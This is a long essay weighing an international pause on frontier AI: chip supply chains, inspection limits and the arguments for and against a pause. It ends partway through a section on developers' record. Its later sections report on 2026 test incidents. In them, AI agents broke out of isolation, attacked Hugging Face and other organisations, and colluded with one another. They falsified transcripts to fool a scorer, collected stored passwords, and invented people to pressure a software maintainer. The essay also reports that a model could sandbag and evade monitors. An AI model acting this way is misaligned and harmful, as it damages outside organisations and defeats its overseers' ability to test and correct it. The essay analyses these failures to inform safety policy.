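Limits on new chips are the easiest part of a pause to enforce, because only a few companies can supply what a chip manufacturer needs. The table combines information from Koopmanschap and Barten, Eichengreen and his co-authors, and a list in PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*.

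| What makers of advanced AI chips need | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits | only ASML, in the Netherlands |
| Precision mirrors for those machines | Zeiss, in Germany |
| Silicon wafers | companies including Shin-Etsu, Sumco and Siltronic |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Manufacture and packaging of the chips | mostly TSMC, in Taiwan |

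A government could count chips as they leave the factory and track each one to a declared data centre. If it could not track a factory's output, it could halt production there. The Netherlands already requires permits for exports of ASML's lithography machines, and PauseAI notes that the machines have remote kill switches. Fithian says China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs components from abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories for frontier AI chips to remain infeasible in the coming years.

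Governments would start with a census of existing chips. Owners would declare what they had, and investigators would compare the declarations with sales records, tax returns and building permits. Fithian expects most businesses to have left records, because a company that buys $10 million of computer equipment has a strong reason to deduct the cost from its taxes.

Inspectors would then need to monitor the declared chips, at first in person, with tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power use and network traffic. They could also rerun some of an owner's declared work to check that the chips had done it. If they were still unsure, they could have the chips switched off. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that monitoring devices secure enough to resist a skilled government would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions could be ready in months. This delay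 is a good reason to build the tools before anyone agrees to a pause.

Frontier training runs are easier for inspectors to detect because they are so large. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra. An owner who secretly repeated this in a declared data centre would have to keep inspectors convinced for months that the chips were serving customers.

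### What inspectors could miss

A census would probably leave many chips unaccounted for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. That is up to ten times as many as Fithian's minimum for Astra. The missing chips are probably scattered, and hiding 100,000 of them in one place would be difficult, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule it out.

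Smaller sites are much harder to find. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt data centre can run about 10,000 H100s and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes, running at full speed, would take to reach the lowest and highest limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Real training runs might take about twice as long.

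| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | What could reveal the site from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | very large buildings and power use |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

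Satellites could therefore help to enforce a limit of 10²⁷ but not one of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose the lower limit, so their plan has to rely on records, informers and inspections to find small sites. A single violation would be less serious than it sounds, because the limit is well below the level they consider dangerous with 2025 methods. Cheats could also spread one training run across many small sites. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a skilled government might evade both measures.

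Better algorithms would make all these problems worse. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s today, then at the slowest rate 10,000 would be enough in about two years, and two chips would be enough in ten years. At the fastest rate, the number would fall to 10,000 in seven months. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but nobody knows by how much. Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that the length of their pause would depend on how quickly training became more efficient.

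The research limits in the draft treaty address this danger, but they work by keeping track of people. Once AI systems could do most of the research, inspectors would also have to monitor what people asked existing models to do. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes restrictions on training, on further training of finished models, and on inference. If a dangerous model already exists, limits on training matter less and governments have to focus on inference. Scher and colleagues want their treaty to take effect before any system can automate AI research. If the companies are as close to that as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* report, there may be little time left for a treaty that focuses on training.

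### Whether other countries could respond in time

Detecting a violation is useful only if other countries still have time to act. Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider what should happen after inspectors find one. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes designing a pause around how long a country would need to build a forbidden system after deciding to break the agreement. The proposal is based on the nuclear deal with Iran, which collapsed. The essay attributes the collapse largely to political pressures unrelated to the deal's design. This is only partly reassuring, since an AI treaty would face political pressures too.

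Breakout time can also shrink while everybody obeys the rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a verified pause between the United States and China in which both sides declare their chips and stop advancing, but computing power keeps growing. If each country's stock of chips doubled every year, a forbidden training run that would take two years at the start of the pause would take about three weeks after five years, using the same share of the country's chips. Monthly inspectors might then arrive too late to stop it.

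A hardwired pause would eventually reverse this trend, because a country that had retired its training chips would have to make new ones before it could cheat on a large scale. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if countries dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain, although they decided against proposing that. A hardwired pause would be most dangerous in its first few years, while the old chips were still running and the tools for monitoring them were unfinished.

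## The case against a pause

Some opponents of a pause agree that AI could cause a catastrophe but expect a pause to make one more likely. Nora Belrose made this case in *AI pause will likely backfire*, a reply to the 2023 open letter. She thinks any realistic pause would leave some countries out, and that AI work would move to them. She also fears that if governments included every country, the global authority enforcing the pause could become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

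Making a pause international therefore answers one of the main objections but strengthens others:

| Objection | One country pauses alone | Verified international pause |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances suddenly when the pause ends | applies | applies, unless the stock of training chips also shrinks |
| Work moves to less careful developers | applies fully | applies only to cheats and countries outside the agreement |
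| Safety researchers lack stronger models to study | applies partly, since they may get access to foreign ones | applies fully |
| Enforcement requires surveillance and concentrates power | applies mildly | applies fully |
| The pause never ends | unlikely, because foreign progress creates pressure to resume | applies fully |

### A sudden jump at the end

An *overhang* is unused hardware or methods that build up during a pause and permit a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose that governments stop frontier training for three years while researchers improve algorithms threefold each year. Afterwards, the same hardware can do 27 times as much:

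3 × 3 × 3 = 27

Belrose worries mainly that chips would keep improving during a pause. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a given sum could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. She thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misalignment comes from sudden advances, which would leave developers little time to notice and correct faults.

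Algorithms would probably improve more slowly if researchers had fewer chips for experiments. The table shows how much this matters over three years. "Half pace" means that three years bring as much progress as 18 months did before.

| During the pause | Gain from algorithms | Gain from better chips | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both improve at the old pace | 27-fold | 2.3-fold | 62-fold |
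| Algorithms at half pace, chips at the old pace | 5.2-fold | 2.3-fold | 12-fold |
| Algorithms at the old pace, no better chips | 27-fold | none | 27-fold |
| Algorithms at half pace, no better chips | 5.2-fold | none | 5.2-fold |

Halting chip production would therefore remove only part of the problem, because algorithmic advances can't be undone. A hardwired pause would do more, because governments would also retire existing training chips. If only a tenth of those chips were left, a 27-fold gain from algorithms would become a net gain of 2.7-fold, and companies would have to wait for factories to make more chips.

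Even a 27-fold jump would equal only about 16 months of ordinary progress if, without a pause, developers would have quadrupled the computing power of their largest training runs every year while algorithms improved threefold, a combined twelvefold annual gain. After a three-year pause, AI would still be 20 months behind where it would have been. The danger is that 16 months of progress might arrive in a single training run.

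Some of the gains might also appear before the pause ended. If governments capped the size of training runs instead of banning them, developers could use better algorithms in models below the cap. Belrose points out that faster chips also improve existing models, by letting them try many answers and check their own work more quickly. Such progress makes a pause less effective but leaves fewer gains to be released when it ends.

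The mathematical model that supports an early pause treats the same build-up as an advantage because it assumes that the danger of an advance rises only in proportion to its speed. Belrose's argument requires the danger to rise more than proportionally, which is plausible if people need a minimum amount of time to find a fault.

### Work that moves elsewhere

Belrose expects some countries to stay out of a pause, or to join and cheat, because they could gain so much money and military power. The researchers who cared least about safety would take jobs with foreign laboratories, since they could work remotely. Illegal laboratories at home could rent computing power abroad. Governments outside the pause would encourage AI companies to get ahead, and as those countries caught up, the ones that had paused would feel pressure to resume in a hurry.

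President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 because he thought it would let China catch up rapidly, according to TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier*. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) makes a similar objection to Sanders's proposed moratorium on new data centres. How much a country would lose by pausing alone depends on its lead. If the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a three-month American pause would halve the United States' lead, and a three-year pause would eliminate it.

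Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers, doubts that this situation is really an arms race. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), she describes a game in which two sides each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs one unit. If either side builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both sides lose ten units. If there is no disaster and only one side has built, it takes ten units from the other. The average results for one side are:

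| Its choice | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each side does best by building only if the other builds. Two sides that trust each other not to build therefore have no reason to start, unlike in an ordinary arms race, where building is always the better choice.

If the chance of disaster is *p*, building against a rival that holds back brings an average gain of 9 − 20*p* units, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is below 45%. Most estimates of the risk are lower, which favours racing under these payoffs. Grace made them up to illustrate her point, though, and she notes that the loss from human extinction would be more than ten times the cost of building AI. If each side lost 100 units in a disaster, the gain would be 9 − 110*p*, and building would be worthwhile only if *p* were below about 8%. A government that accepted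 Hinton's 10% and knew that its rival had stopped would then do better to stop too. If the rival kept building, however, the government would do better to build unless *p* were above 90%, whichever figure is used for the loss.

The game therefore supports the objection to pausing alone but weakens the objection to a verified agreement. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI risk consultancy Gladstone AI, says that the technology to verify confidently that China has stopped does not exist yet. Until it does, each government might reasonably fear that it alone has paused.

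Grace also gives an example in which one side should put all its effort into safety even though its rival is racing. The example assumes that misaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. A side that works only on safety is certain to lose, but the rival gets half the benefit of that side's safety research. In the model, that benefit is worth more than a chance of winning with unsafe AI. The result depends on the rival using the research. Grace says her models probably aren't very good, and claims only that they make it far from obvious that racing is wise.

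In an exchange under *AI pause will likely backfire*, one of Belrose's critics saw a national pause as a stopgap that would make stronger international rules possible. Belrose replied that supporters could not assume it would lead to a global pause, and had to ask whether it would do more harm than good if it didn't. That is a fair demand, and a national pause with a short time limit would meet it better than an open-ended one, because the country could resume development before it had lost its lead.

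### Whether safety researchers need stronger models

Belrose argues that people learn to make AI safe by trying methods on real systems and correcting what goes wrong. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to GPT-4 and weaker models. She thinks the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 show what would have followed. Researchers had no general AI systems to study, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and small experiments, which in her view achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas. Once language models were available, OpenAI and Anthropic learned to use human ratings to turn them into helpful assistants. That work also made the models more useful, and Belrose concludes that safety research and capabilities research are almost inseparable.

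Later events support part of this argument. To learn how models behave when they recognise a test, researchers needed models capable of recognising one. Belrose also thought that alignment research was keeping up well, but three years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Readers of Belrose's essay questioned whether researchers can learn enough by observing a model. They argued that nobody could reliably distinguish a model that would behave well in any situation from one that would do so only in situations like those in its training. Belrose agreed that this was the important question, but thought the evidence from language models suggested that good behaviour would carry over fairly well to new situations. If her critics are right, researchers could observe more with stronger models but still not know whether it was safe to continue.

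A pause now would also leave researchers with far better models than GPT-4 to work on. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed an indefinite pause on the largest training runs at the New York Times' DealBook Summit in November 2026. He wanted companies to use the time to make existing models more reliable and secure, remove hidden backdoors and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). That work could keep researchers busy for a long time, but they could not study problems that appear only in more capable systems.

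Some people would therefore delay a pause until AI can help more with safety research. *AI pause the case for ASAP*, a 2026 forum post, argues against waiting, mainly because stopping takes time, during which AI would keep becoming more dangerous, and because governments that have managed one pause will find it easier to manage another. One reader doubted the second reason because Covid-19 restrictions may have made people less willing to accept restrictions again. Another replied that most people would hardly notice a halt to AI research, whereas lockdowns disrupted everybody's life.

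The argument for delaying a pause is strongest when one country would pause alone, because it can stop only for as long as its lead lasts and may need that time more later. An international pause would not be limited by one country's lead.

Campaigning for a pause could also make other safety measures harder to pass. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, recommends an essay predicting that the campaign will probably fail and leave AI politics in a much worse state. Hendrycks, however, used to favour narrow technical rules but now wants "a more blunt intervention" because, he says, AI companies blocked those rules for years.

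### Surveillance and power

Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said on the same DealBook panel as Hendrycks that enforcing a ban on AI training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state", Constantin reports. Hendrycks's proposal is narrower than a ban on all training. It would exempt specialised systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and companies could keep selling access to their existing models.

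Hodak's warning is exaggerated for the first years of such a pause but could become more accurate later. As long as a frontier training run needs about 100,000 chips, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres, and most people would never meet an inspector. But if two chips were enough after ten years, as Barnett's slowest rate of algorithmic progress implies, inspectors would have to search homes and small offices. Unless algorithmic progress slowed greatly or governments removed most training chips, a long pause would become either more intrusive or less effective.

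Grace thinks people too readily imagine a world government when they hear about coordination. Countries have largely refrained from cloning humans without any explicit agreement, and a scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. She also counts nuclear non-proliferation as an impressive success. However, the world could tolerate some failures in both cases. The surveillance objection is strongest against supporters of a pause who would tolerate no violations, because they would need to catch every violator.

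Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restrictions could raise the risk by concentrating AI in a few companies. This is a better objection to a licensing system, which lets approved companies keep advancing, than to a pause that stops the leaders too. Gyges, who opposes a pause, estimates that only about five companies do frontier research now. A pause would not create this concentration, but it could preserve it by preventing newcomers from training competing models.

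Exemptions would make concentration much worse. One reader of *AI pause the case for ASAP* suspected that any pause governments adopted would let the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, have the most advanced AI. *Reason* gives further grounds for distrusting the government as an enforcer. Anthropic had refused to approve a military contract unless the Department of Defense promised not to use Anthropic's technology for autonomous killer robots or mass surveillance of Americans. The department labelled the company a supply-chain threat, which would have forced major businesses to cut ties with it.

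In June 2026 the US government used an export control to ban Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira welcomed the ban because it proved that governments could stop an AI company, although he called the reasons for it "boneheaded". Prakash Narayanan, a host of the programme on which Shapira appeared, worried that such unstructured regulation looked selective and almost vengeful. A published limit that applied to every developer, including the government, would give officials less room to favour or punish particular companies.

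### How often societies hold technology back

Belrose puts the burden of proof on people who want a moratorium because governments do not pause most new technologies. A reader of Belrose's essay answered that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe, so anybody who thinks AI's risk is significant has already met that burden. Grace disputes the idea that restraint is unusual in the first place. She lists technologies that she believes are valuable but that people have developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have, because of worries about safety or ethics:

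- The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.
- Early researchers on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) organised a moratorium on their own work, then replaced it with guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.
- Caution has slowed nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering.
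- Few people anywhere pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of humans.

Grace adds that valuable technologies can be slow to develop even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. She concludes that economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people commonly think.

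Her examples are good evidence against the claim that nobody can stop a profitable technology, but weaker evidence that rival powers would give up AI. A country that gives up human cloning does not fear that a rival will use clones to defeat it. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and Belrose points out that the major powers raced to build them.

### Whether a pause would ever end

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a pause would end progress for good. The essay appeared on LessWrong on 30 November. It attributes AI progress to two forces, the gradual improvement of chips and the rapid growth of investment. Investment depends on confidence, and investors who have lost it may not come back for a long time. wolajacy therefore expects a pause to bring an "AI winter", in which money and interest disappear and only the slow improvement of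 chips remains. The essay also claims that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk.

Investors do react strongly to the idea. Shares in Nvidia, AMD and Intel fell in September 2026 on mere talk of a pause. But under Hendrycks's proposal, AI companies could keep earning money from existing models. Better chips would also keep making training cheaper unless governments stopped their development. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 2.5 years, it will grow a hundredfold in about 17 years without any increase in spending, so the delay would be long but far from permanent.

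The precedents Grace cites make a pause look feasible, but they also suggest that it could last a very long time. She expects any delay to be finite by default and finds it hard to understand the fear that AI research would never restart. In her examples, the DNA researchers lifted their moratorium and continued under new rules, but the ban on strep A trials lasted for decades, and restrictions on human cloning show no sign of ending. A reader of *AI pause the case for ASAP* uses nuclear power, another of her examples, as a reason never to pause AI at all.

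This objection and the overhang objection are hard to make against the same pause. Little unused progress will build up if investors leave and research withers, and companies that have years of unused progress will have a strong reason to resume as soon as the law allows. Opponents can still fear both outcomes, since nobody knows in advance which would happen.

Governments could reduce both dangers by raising the training limit in steps, on dates announced when the pause begins. Investors would know when growth was due to return, and no single step would release all the accumulated progress. Belrose doubts this would work well, because the hardware available for training would still grow faster during the steps than without a pause. She also expects the decision to become a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research, in which case governments might abandon the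 schedule.

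## Whether safeguards hold: evidence from tests and incidents

In 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. These incidents are the most direct evidence so far on whether safeguards hold, the first point on which supporters of layered engineering and supporters of a pause disagree. In every case, the testers had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

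### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software weakness into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone without internet access, but agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control over part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

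Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 agents that had been communicating for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

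The trouble seems to have started with impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get passing scores on tasks they could not do. This would be more serious than copying solutions, because a way to fool the scorer would work on every task rather than just one.

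The agents' interest in their own records supports the second account. At least 20% of the agents the investigators sampled expressed clear interest in tampering with the transcripts of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified output. The investigators found only small test falsifications, intended to deceive the scorer rather than people, but could not rule out having missed larger ones.

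The agents' reasoning also showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, partly to help the others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. By the end of July, there was a real case of the collusion between AI systems that Dung and Mai had considered, although the agents colluded against a scorer rather than people.

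### Which layers failed at OpenAI

OpenAI's report makes it possible to follow the attack through several layers of protection.

| Layer | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training | it rewarded some forbidden behaviour, which became more common as training continued |
| Isolation | agents reached the internet in May, and again on 8 July after repairs |
| Monitoring | staff noticed forbidden activity around 26 May, and alerts followed on 27 June and 5 July |
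| Response | staff let the tests continue in June and restarted them on 7 July |
| Investigation | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The June monitor raised an alert about the agents' activity, but staff traced the activity to the tests and decided that stopping was unnecessary. A better monitor would not have helped unless somebody had acted on its alerts.

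The repairs of early July were more worrying for anyone who expects engineers to fix faults as they appear. OpenAI put a rebuilt internal service into use on 6 July, and agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours later. On 19 July agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some for the company's security monitoring tool. A failure of isolation had also exposed part of the monitoring layer, which is one way a common-cause failure can begin.

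OpenAI similarly concluded that security controls must be independent of one another. It stopped training the model mainly responsible and added separate network barriers. New monitors read models' reasoning and alert staff, who should pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says these monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. It also says the instructions and software it uses in its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in these tests.

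Both claims are encouraging, but OpenAI made them about an attack it had already studied, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine the safeguards. An earlier alarm would also have helped only if staff had taken it more seriously than they took the one in June.

### The incidents at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, starting in April. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an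 alignment failure.

The three models behaved differently when they met signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its targets were real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, but concluded again that it was in a simulation and published a malicious program that ran on 15 real systems. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped after concluding that its target was real, but it had already broken into a company's application. Anthropic finds this pattern hopeful but cautions that it did not come from a controlled comparison.

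The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its own incident on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of those runs, the model took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Such actions occurred in 21% of the 43 Mythos runs, 3% of the 35 Sol runs and none of the 44 runs with other models. These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, partly because some agents reused accounts and material that earlier agents had left behind.

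In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Scientific American points out that the agents did not break out of their test environment, since AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

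Some of AISI's tasks wrongly appeared to have no permitted solution, which probably encouraged the behaviour. But agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so better tasks would remove only some of the danger.

The three incidents differ greatly in scale and in how quickly people contained them:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
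| Agents or runs in total | tens of thousands of agents | 141,006 runs | 122 runs |
| Agents or runs involved | about 1,200 agents, 700 of them in the attack | 6 runs | 10 runs |
| Effect outside | Hugging Face breached, with limited access to other services | three organisations breached | no harm found |
| Time until containment | about 12 days | about three months for the earliest | about three days |

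Nothing in these accounts suggests that a model wanted to harm people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted too literally. But Carlsmith's argument does not require malice, only that systems seek power as a means to other goals. OpenAI's agents did this on a very small scale when they collected passwords, computers and allies in order to pass a test.

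### Whether tests and monitors still work

Outsiders learned much of this by reading the agents' *chains of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. In a September report in Fortune (2026), an expert says that reading them was one of the only ways to reconstruct the July attack. *Monitorability*, the extent to which such reasoning reveals misbehaviour, declined in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month.

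OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could sandbag (deliberately do badly in tests) without detection, and could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the company's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI acknowledging that monitorability also declined in its standard evaluations, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company calling the decline "substantial".

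OpenAI also conceded that if Astra tried to sandbag secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", according to Transformer. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks. This was a suspicion, but OpenAI's concession means that its tests could not easily disprove it.

Astra nonetheless looks safer than Sol on several of OpenAI's other measures. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. The number of flags depends on two things:

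flags = misbehaviour × share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches

If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, the number of flags would halve even if behaviour had not improved. Nobody has shown that detection fell this far. Forkast reports that a monitor that sees only actions detects Astra's misbehaviour more easily than Sol's, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

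In AISI's tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to a September report by The Next Web. A more skilful model will complete more of the attacks it attempts, so the gap does not measure willingness alone. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope.

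*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, adds to the uncertainty. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. If a model recognised tests at that rate, behaved perfectly whenever it did, and misbehaved 1% of the time otherwise, testers would see misbehaviour in 0.59% of cases. They would still detect the problem but underestimate its frequency by about two-fifths.

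That calculation assumes that researchers know how often the model recognises a test, which they infer largely from its written reasoning. OpenAI warns that reasoning about grading and oversight may not stay legible. If the model actually recognised 95% of tests, the same testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.05% of cases, a twentieth of the true rate. Evaluation awareness and falling monitorability are therefore more dangerous together than either alone.

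A model can also believe it is in a test when it is not. Mythos 5 published its malicious program on the real internet because it had concluded it was in a simulation. More realistic tests may make a model less likely to behave differently for testers, but they could also make it more likely to mistake real people and companies for part of a test.

### Evidence that developers can repair faults

Some results support the case for safety engineering. Anthropic used AI systems as automated alignment researchers, and the systems mitigated all ten of their target failures. If AI can do much of this work, safety research might keep pace with more capable models, as Shah and colleagues hope. However, ten successes are a small sample. A method that works 74% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. The automated researchers also worked on known failures, whereas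 the July attack combined behaviours that OpenAI had not recognised as a serious danger.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a model it released in September, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as "low". Anthropic's staff know the model better than outsiders do, but the company has a commercial reason to conclude that the model is safe. An independent assessment that reached the same rating would be stronger evidence.

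The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that tests can change what a company does. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. But its predecessor was a model that OpenAI had advertised as the most aligned in the world, so good alignment results for one model are a weak guide to the next.

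### Two readings of the record

Supporters of layered engineering can read the incidents as ordinary faults. Testers left a connection open, set impossible tasks, discounted alerts and switched off safeguards that their products normally have. If they are right, breaches should become rarer and shorter as repairs take effect, even while models become more capable. The remaining breaches should come mostly from places nobody has repaired.

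A serious breach by a model running with its full product safeguards and the new monitors would count heavily against this reading, as would a more capable model repeatedly defeating repairs soon after engineers made them. The failure of OpenAI's early July repairs is a warning of this kind, though engineers made them in two days, before they understood what the agents were doing.

Supporters of a pause can read the same incidents as evidence that safeguards fail together as AI becomes more capable. They can point out that training had encouraged the behaviour that isolation was supposed to contain, and that the reasoning that the new monitors rely on is becoming less informative. They would expect future breaches to defeat several safeguards at once, with less warning, and developers' own test results to look increasingly favourable compared with outsiders' results.

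This second reading would lose support if several generations of more capable models passed demanding independent tests, and if, when one safeguard failed, others usually caught the problem. It would also lose support if models became easier to monitor again, especially if monitors kept detecting misbehaviour that outside red teams had planted without telling the monitors' operators.

Breaches alone are not enough to choose between the readings. If harm occurs only when every layer fails, every harmful incident will involve the failure of every layer, whether or not the failures share a cause. Choosing requires knowing how often a second safeguard catches what the first one misses. In the earlier example, where each layer fails 10% of the time, the second layer should also fail in 10% of the cases where the first does if they are independent, but in about 27% if a fifth of each layer's failures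 come from a shared cause. Records of about 35 failures of the first layer would usually be enough to tell the two apart.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For this comparison, the records would also need to include failures that another safeguard caught, which companies have less reason to publish.

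On present evidence, the first reading explains Anthropic's incidents well and many of AISI's, since open internet access and faulty tasks contributed to both. The second reading better explains the evidence on monitoring. Engineers can close a connection or correct a task, but OpenAI is still investigating why Astra's reasoning reveals less and what this means for later models.

### Why the record gives no probability of extinction

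It is unclear even how often AI systems misbehave in tests. Anthropic found misbehaviour in about 0.004% of the runs it reviewed and AISI in 8.2%, nearly 2,000 times as often. The two organisations used different tasks, models and internet settings, so neither figure applies to AI systems in general. People regained control in each of these incidents, and even a reliable rate of hacking in tests would not measure the chance that a system would seek lasting power over people, obtain it and keep it.

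The incidents can still reasonably change someone's estimate. A reader might start with Carlsmith's 40% probability that alignment is difficult and keep his probabilities for the other five premises. The revised estimate would then depend on how much more likely these incidents were if alignment is difficult than if it is not.

| How many times more likely | Alignment is difficult | Existential catastrophe |
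|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 42% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 57% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 77% | 9.9% |

Nobody has measured the ratio, but someone who sees only ordinary faults would choose a number near the top of the table, and someone who thinks the layers are failing together would choose one near the bottom.

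## Whether developers and states can slow down: the record

Whichever reading of the incidents is right, safeguards will sometimes fall short, and someone must then be willing to stop. In September 2026, Altman and Amodei both said that AI development needed to slow down. ABC News expected this rare agreement to be harder to put into practice (*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training twice that year without a government order, and each judged for itself when it was safe to continue.

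### What the companies had promised

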